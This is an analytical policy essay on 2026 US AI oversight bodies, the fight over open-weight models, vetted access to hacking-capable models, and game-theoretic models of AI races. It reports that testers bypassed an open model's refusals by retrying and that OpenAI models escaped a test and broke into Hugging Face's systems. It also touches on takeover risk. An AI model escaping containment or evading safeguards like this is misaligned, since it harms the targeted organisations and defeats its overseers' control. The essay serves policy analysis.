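In autumn 2026 the United States announced an agreement and two new government bodies concerned with controlling AI. None of them licenses developers, monitors computing power or users, or merges companies, so they are not evidence that the chain has begun, but they do show where the authority to take such steps might end up.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and an order signed the same day told federal agencies to use it (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The companies accepted internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards (Outlook India, *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*).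 The agreement is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to compel a company to do anything, but it may establish practices, such as regular outside audits, that a later law could make compulsory.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees all US intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drawing on press accounts of the Force's charter, names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, who previously led Trump's AI policy, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

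The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Counting from the announcement, the deadline falls at the start of February 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force is expected to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

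The Force can study, coordinate and recommend, but it cannot fine a company or block a model. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. This requirement would help officials spot an attack early, but it would also give the government sensitive information about private companies, and the head of the intelligence agencies would be well placed to receive it. According to Outlook India, the *Washington Post* reported that those agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

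The brief on civil liberties could be a real check or a formality. None of the four people leading the Force runs an office whose main job is protecting civil liberties, and the Force answers to the president, not to Congress. The Force's other aim is to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Forethought's worry about a project justified by the race with China would apply to any body with that aim.

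Democratic critics mostly complained that the Force was too weak. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Because the Force has no basis in law, the next president could easily abolish it, and Congress has set no limits on what it may do.

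The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, has more direct access to enforcement powers because the department can already investigate, sue and prosecute. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, created it in a memorandum of 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its functions, including organising the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, recommending priorities, preventing investigations from overlapping and serving as the main contact with Clayton's Force. The memorandum identifies the threat as misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

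At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle a case. They can skip this step in urgent situations, such as an imminent danger to the public, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. This should keep two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same company. In principle, it also gives a few officials close to the attorney general early warning of cases against companies that the president likes or dislikes. The memorandum creates no new crimes and gives the task force no say over who may build AI.

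On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge the compliance programmes of firms that develop, deploy or use AI. These programmes are the internal systems companies use to prevent and detect lawbreaking, and prosecutors commonly consider them when deciding whether to charge a company or what settlement to accept. The guidance could therefore give companies a reason to maintain the internal controls they voluntarily accepted in September. It applies only when prosecutors are already looking at a company, and it does not let them approve or forbid a model in advance.

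Congress remains an independent check on this. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* predicted that the Democratic majorities elected in November would investigate the AI companies and disapprove of those that had grown close to the president.

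## Limits on access to models, and the advantage of large companies

Limiting access to models is a lighter way to prevent misuse than central control, which puts developers under the authority of the state. In 2026, governments and companies considered or tried two kinds of limit. A government can restrict open-weight models, so that nobody can download a capable system and run it unobserved. A developer can reserve its most dangerous capabilities for users it has checked. Either limit could keep a weak actor from getting a weapon, but it could also leave a few large companies with less competition and more say over what everyone else can do.

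### Why open weights worry regulators

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it would have over a closed model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss is permanent. The developer can no longer watch for signs of an attack, repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw a model that turns out to be too dangerous, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on or run it on a private machine.

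A copy of a model's weights retains its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When AISI gave hacking tasks to V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed the model to help write attack software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

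How much this matters depends on what open models can do. Closed models are still the strongest, so analysts usually measure how many months the best open models lag behind them. AISI measured this gap with 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert, and a set of longer simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On the longer attacks, it matched a model that Anthropic had released the previous November. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a newer Anthropic model for eleven steps and then stalled. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

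Open models also cost less to run. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

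Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, and a model with too few public results gets no score.

| Tester | What it measured | Open models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
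| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

The tests differ, so the last row doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind since AISI's measurement. AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow, while Epoch AI saw the general gap widen slightly. The lag is under a year in every row, so defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to prepare before similar models become available to everyone without the safeguards.

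### How limits could favour large companies

A business that can download a good enough open model does not have to accept the price a company charges for a closed one, and a limit on open weights would take that choice away. According to Carey in *Mozilla Report*, the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell in three years from $20 to 40 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, attributes most of that fall to open-weight releases.

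Some evidence suggests that price has little effect on how much customers use a model. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, and found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If price matters this little to customers, a cheap open model puts little competitive pressure on an expensive closed one. But the estimate compares different models, and the more expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show how a company's customers would respond to an equally good model at a fraction of the price.

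Closed models still outperform open ones on the hardest work. Carey reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests long tasks that a model carries out by itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. Customers with a lot of routine work, for which an open model is good enough, would probably lose most from a restriction on open models.

Instead of banning the publication of model weights, a government could require tests and paperwork first. That would also favour large companies, because much of the cost would be the same for applicants of any size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permit required $5 million of testing and legal work. It would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. Real developers also differ in scale. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for OpenAI, imply that OpenAI used about eleven times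 as much computation to train GPT-5 as the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI used for its open model Kimi K2.5.

Leading companies also have less reason to publish their models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a developer that can sell its model directly or let specialist firms adapt it and share the revenue. In this economic model, the better the developer's AI is at the start, the more the developer gains by keeping it closed, since it can earn subscription and licence fees without the specialists' improvements. Google fits this pattern, as it publishes weaker models and keeps its best ones to itself. If this is right, a rule against open release would mostly burden companies that are trying to catch up, because the leaders would have kept their best models closed anyway.

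Fewer researchers could study the models, too. Outsiders can query a closed model, but some safety research requires the weights, and AISI lists its own transparency team among those who depend on open weights. Without open models, such work would move inside the companies or to the few institutes they gave access. The countervailing risk here is misalignment rather than concentration of power, because outsiders would be less likely to notice when a model behaves badly for reasons its developer has missed.

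The last difficulty is that national rules apply only within national borders. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the past year on the main site for sharing open models, according to its owner, Hugging Face (2026). Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, account for close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, nearly triple their share in January.

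If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, developers could still use the Chinese models. If it stopped Americans from using Chinese models, law-abiding businesses would lose their cheapest supplier, while a criminal could still download a copy. In the worked example earlier, central control cut the risk of misuse from 6% to 3%. Suppose a rule on open weights would have the same effect if it reached every attacker, but three-quarters of them could switch to a foreign model. The rule would then cut the risk by only 0.75 percentage points, and a side effect that raised another risk by one point would outweigh the benefit.

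A restriction would achieve more if the most dangerous models came only from countries that enforced it. It could also be useful without the deletion of old copies, because the main worry is about models that nobody has published yet.

A company with few rivals can charge more and choose its customers, but courts, tax offices and regulators can still act against it. A limit on open weights would raise the risk of power concentration only if the remaining companies became so important that governments could not risk confronting them, or if one of them gained the kind of exclusive access that makes a seizure of power possible. Both are plausible if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, but a large market share alone would not produce either.

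### What the market figures measure

Companies that sell closed models already earn nearly all the revenue. Mozilla reported in 2026 that open models handle "roughly a third" of real-world AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* draws on the same report but puts open models' share of use at 20%, counted in tokens. The lower figure agrees with the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, an article on a study by two economists. They found that closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, and cost six times as much on average. These numbers are consistent, since a fifth of the use at a sixth of the price brings in about 4% of the revenue. If open models had a third of the use and still earned 4% of the revenue, closed models would have to cost about twelve times as much.

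Both the economists and Mozilla relied on data from OpenRouter, which excludes people who type questions into ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from a closed developer. The data may therefore overstate the share of open models. It also excludes anyone who runs an open model on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. The market has moved quickly, and if Rogin and Frankel's figure is right, the older estimates of open models' share are already too low for this group of users.

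Open models' 4% share of revenue may understate how much they matter to competition, because a free alternative can hold down a rival's prices without earning anything. But revenue also pays for the next generation of models, and 96% of it goes to closed developers. Practical obstacles may also help explain the gap between use and revenue. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% use open models but only 51% have put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blames missing tools and support more than the quality of the models.

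Mozilla and the Linux Foundation both campaign for open software and have signed a public letter against restrictions, so they are not neutral. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a middle way between banning open release and leaving it unrestricted, is more cautious and notes that few studies look specifically at the economic effects of open models.

### The fight over a ban in 2026

The dispute escalated after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model scored 57 on one widely used index of AI capability, three points behind the best closed American model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training another model on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

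Administration officials considered official cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which also reports that the Commerce Department had studied putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List the year before. Americans need a licence to do business with companies on that list. The options also included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

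American businesses objected quickly. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that on 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government, saying that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among the AI giants. Two days later 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter against "premature restrictions".

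In the letter reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They defend distillation as a common technique and want the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

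Early reports of which companies had not signed were out of date within days. On the day of publication, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as absent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that he was glad to see the letter, and OpenAI then signed it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

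Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of open and closed models alike, which would stop short of a ban (The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The same rules might still affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer that failed a review could add monitoring, remove some users and apply again. An open developer could not rely on either measure, because both stop working once the weights are public. A regulator who believes open weights are more dangerous would consider that result reasonable, but a competitor might see it as effectively a ban.

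The White House took the opposite approach. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The programme therefore covers models that their developers can still withdraw, but not Chinese models that nobody can withdraw because their weights are public.

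The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would generally stop federal agencies from using AI made in China, but it would not restrict private users. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States should compete in open models instead of retreating from them.

By mid-October 2026 Washington had imposed no general ban on publishing, downloading or running open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the Commerce Department had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation either. The binding limits applied to what public bodies may buy. Private companies were adding their own limits. Anthropic, which said that industrial-scale distillation had targeted its models, stopped users from editing a conversation's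 history because such edits can be used to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, such measures could leave open models further behind without any new law.

### Who profits, and whether openness spreads power

Each side in this dispute makes a safety argument and stands to make money if it wins. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds while both were preparing to go public. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their lead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters on 23 July that he had taken no part in talks with the administration about a ban. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market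 power.

The supporters of open weights have equally plain interests. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers. All six signed the letter, and all six earn money when thousands of businesses run their own models. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to measurements from bodies such as AISI, which sells neither models nor chips.

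Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, question whether open models disperse power. They grant that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt a system, but building a large model and running it for many users takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and human labour, and a few companies control most of these. Those companies also shape the standard programming tools, so outsiders who build on "open" AI may improve products that the same companies sell. A company can also invoke openness to fend off regulation.

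Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Open models were legal and freely available throughout, yet closed developers collected 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter. Businesses often run open models on computers they rent from large cloud companies. Mozilla adds that the software between a model and its user, which determines what the model can access and do, can affect performance more than a change of model. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reduce the power of whoever controls that software.

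Other evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim. Despite American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek built models only months behind those of the American leaders, so concentrated computing power did not keep challengers out. But their success has spread power between countries more than among the public, and Rogin and Frankel report a fear that Beijing could gain influence over technical standards and safety rules if the world builds on Chinese models.

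If Widder, Whittaker and West are mostly right, both camps overstate how much restricting open weights would change. Open weights would do less to prevent a concentration of power than the letter's signatories believe, so limiting them would do less harm to competition than the signatories fear.

### Vetted access to Mythos and Astra

Developers can restrict who uses a model's dangerous capabilities, even without any rule on open weights. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software. It gave a small number of partners access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

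OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

At first the companies chose the users themselves, often including large business customers. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

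A company that controls the list of who gets access to a model can favour its best customers or leave out a competitor. If officials control the list instead, they can favour companies that are friendly to the president, which is also a worry about offices that license companies to build models. A place on the list is valuable because members can repair their own systems and learn to work with a stronger model while their competitors wait.

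Vetted access prevents a weak attacker from signing up for the most capable hacking tool. It does nothing against an attacker who steals the weights, and little against a malicious vetted user who can pass an attack off as a security test.

The protection is also temporary. If open models follow by four to seven months, as AISI measured, everyone will soon have the restricted capability. It might take longer this time, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not assume that open models will match them as quickly.

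There are signs that defenders used the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after the release of Mythos as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. The timing fits Project Glasswing's purpose, but it can't establish how many of the flaws the project's partners found, since people outside the programme were also looking for flaws with other models.

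Finding a flaw helps only if the fix reaches users before attackers can exploit the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches people's computers. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Any fix that a vetted partner publishes could therefore help someone with an open model build an attack, so fast updates become more important as partners publish more fixes.

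Defenders outside the group also benefit somewhat. A hospital that runs a well-known operating system is safer when the system's maker is a vetted partner and fixes its flaws. But the hospital's own software and that of its smaller suppliers do not get this attention. Hospitals and similar organisations also tend to be slow to install updates.

An attack that July is the clearest example of what outsiders lose. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but this failed because the safeguards could not identify its work as defensive. His team then used GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", as Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports.

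Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit organisation SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot, so the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. One successful defence by a company with many machine-learning engineers doesn't refute him, but the episode shows that a safeguard against misuse can block a legitimate defender in the middle of an attack, when there is no time to apply for vetted status.

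It also shows how the two limits on access could add to each other. Hugging Face could fall back on a Chinese open model because Washington had not restricted such models. Under a ban, it would have had to find an American open model that was good enough, or persuade a closed company to lift its safeguards during the attack.

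## Racing after a rival's attack, and weaker safety work

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company's test. If a foreign state had ordered it, officials in Washington might have concluded that the United States urgently needed more powerful AI.

Some argue that racing after a rival's attack creates a new danger, because the attack makes coming second look much worse and the government then presses developers to finish their next systems sooner. Testing comes late in development, so a developer that is behind schedule can easily save time by cutting it short. It may then release a misaligned system that longer tests would have exposed. A rival that pulls ahead without attacking can have the same effect.

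Any of these steps might not happen. The government might instead spend money on defending networks or punish the attacker with sanctions, and neither response would cause anyone to rush safety tests.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

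A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

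If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose safety level s, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, so it loses 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. The general formula for n teams is s = μ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

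If the enmity had been 0.5, the formula would have given complete safety. So an attack that doubled the enmity between these two teams would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, although neither team had become better or worse at building AI.

The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the formulas in the paper with μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
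|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by skimping on safety. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. In that case, with μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

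Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams, so the leader takes less care when a rival is close. An attack may therefore increase the risk in two ways, by increasing enmity and by showing how capable the rival is.

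These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that there is a single race with a single winner, that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that nobody can negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce their number, but a merger would also concentrate power, as Forethought warned about a single Western project.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adapts the idea to two states. Each can pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the outcome may depend on whether they trust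 each other, or a cautious leader may pause while the other state races to catch up.

So the effect of an attack may depend on what governments learn from it. An attack that the rival fully controlled makes the rival's victory look worse, which favours racing. One in which the AI escaped the attacker's control makes a catastrophe look worse, which favours a pause. Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, and cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what governments fear, and they may not share the public's view.

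### What haste does to safety work

A race can weaken safety work even if developers run every test they planned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this with a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the level it has reached. Tests can warn the developer that its capability is about to exceed what it can handle safely. But the warning helps only if the developer can then stop, and in a race it may feel that it can't. The number of tests a company runs therefore doesn't show whether competition has made them less useful.

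Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If it doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers who would have had twelve months to study a system and use it in their own safety work get six. A race also moves staff and computing power from safety work to making systems more capable.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them, and that those systems could do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to help align more powerful AI. If these supporters are right, slowing down would also delay safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that addressing many of the dangers also requires laws, treaties and new institutions. For example, a treaty to stop the loser of a race from starting a war depends on negotiation between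 governments, which better AI can speed up only to a limited extent.

This reply is convincing for treaties but doesn't settle the technical question. A race gives researchers better tools but less time to use them, and it isn't clear which matters more. Speed would help researchers who mostly lack strong systems to study and hurt those who mostly lack time.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Developers may also disagree honestly about whether a system is safe, and the one that sees the least danger will go first. Dung also worked on the two-state model, so the agreement between these critiques counts for less than it would if they came from independent researchers.

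### Fear of a worse winner

The main case for racing is that it could prevent misuse. A government that expects a worse regime to get the most powerful AI has a reason to build it first, even at some risk of losing control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024. He added that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to slow down and work on safety at the dangerous moment without falling behind.

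In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions, which partly supports this argument. But deciding to race does not guarantee a large lead, and close races are more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government bent on dominance would use its lead for safety. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that China would not attack first. They also argue that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States.

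Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon; that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world; that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that another actor is already racing or probably will.

Then they revise the payoffs step by step. The numbers show only how a state ranks the outcomes:

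| Outcome for a state | Case for racing | Adding the dangers of a race | Doubting that the winner can dominate | Adding gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. At the end, they face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which a state does best to race only if its rival does.

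The argument for holding back depends mostly on the last revision. In the third column, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate the world therefore aren't enough to justify holding back. The argument also needs real gains from cooperation, such as shared safety research or limits that both sides can check. If the final numbers are taken literally, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too.

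Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to follow. They do not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a calculation in a 2023 online discussion that shows how much depends on the rival's reaction. He was explaining why the claim that racing is suicidal does not persuade developers. A developer might believe that moving faster raises the risk of doom by only 0.03 percentage points for every 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future.

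Suppose the developer values a future it controls at 1 and a ruined future at 0. Taking 1% of the future from a rival gains it 1% of the difference in value between its own future and the rival's. The extra risk loses it about 0.03% of the value of the whole future. The gain and loss are equal if the developer values the rival's future at 0.97, so it will want to race unless it thinks that future would be at least that good, which few people believe of their rivals.

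This result assumes that one developer's speed hardly changes the total risk, because somebody else would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. If the rival also speeds up, the developer might keep only a fifth of its gain while the added risk doubles. It would then be accepting 0.06 percentage points of risk for 0.2% of the future, and the break-even value would fall from 0.97 to 0.70. A developer that thinks its rival's future would be 80% as good as its own would race in the first case and hold back in the second. If the rival fully matches the speedup, the developer gains nothing and still adds risk.

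The calculation also leaves out the other developers. If ten developers each tried to gain another 10% of the future, they would together add 3 percentage points to the risk, and their gains would cancel out. Christiano thought that developers should stop racing if the chance of an AI takeover was 10%, and he did not offer his figure as a defence of racing. He thought it would be easier to persuade the public and policymakers to reject such a risk than to persuade developers that racing was against their own interests.

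### Threats of sabotage and promises of restraint

A state that fears a race can also try to stop its rival from competing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to build a superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covert means or cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres as a last resort. Each state would hold back for fear of the others, much as nuclear powers deter one another. The paper presents this as a balance that may soon exist, not as a call to attack anyone.

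The main objection is that deterrence could replace a race with a war. As AI projects improve their computer security, missile strikes might become the only way to threaten them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training a forbidden system there. Deterrence would also weaken over time, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. In the meantime, it might give researchers more years to work on safety. Since a race also raises the risk of nuclear war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous.

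In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for mutual restraint instead, starting from the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would see any project to build it as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower would be as dangerous as losing a war. The few people controlling the system would also have the same advantage over their own country.

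Secrecy would not solve the problem. If foreign spies could steal the work, the rival would keep up, and if they could not, the rival would have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman therefore also see a trust dilemma. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough, especially since satellites can see the huge data centres such a project would need.

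They also describe how a state could rationally choose to build a superintelligence. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building reduces the danger from 20% to 10%. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would make holding back safer.

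Here too, the choice depends on how bad the state thinks each outcome would be. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. Holding back then means a 2% risk of an uncontrolled AI and an 18% risk of Chinese domination. If the state thinks an uncontrolled AI is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination, it should hold back even without an agreement.

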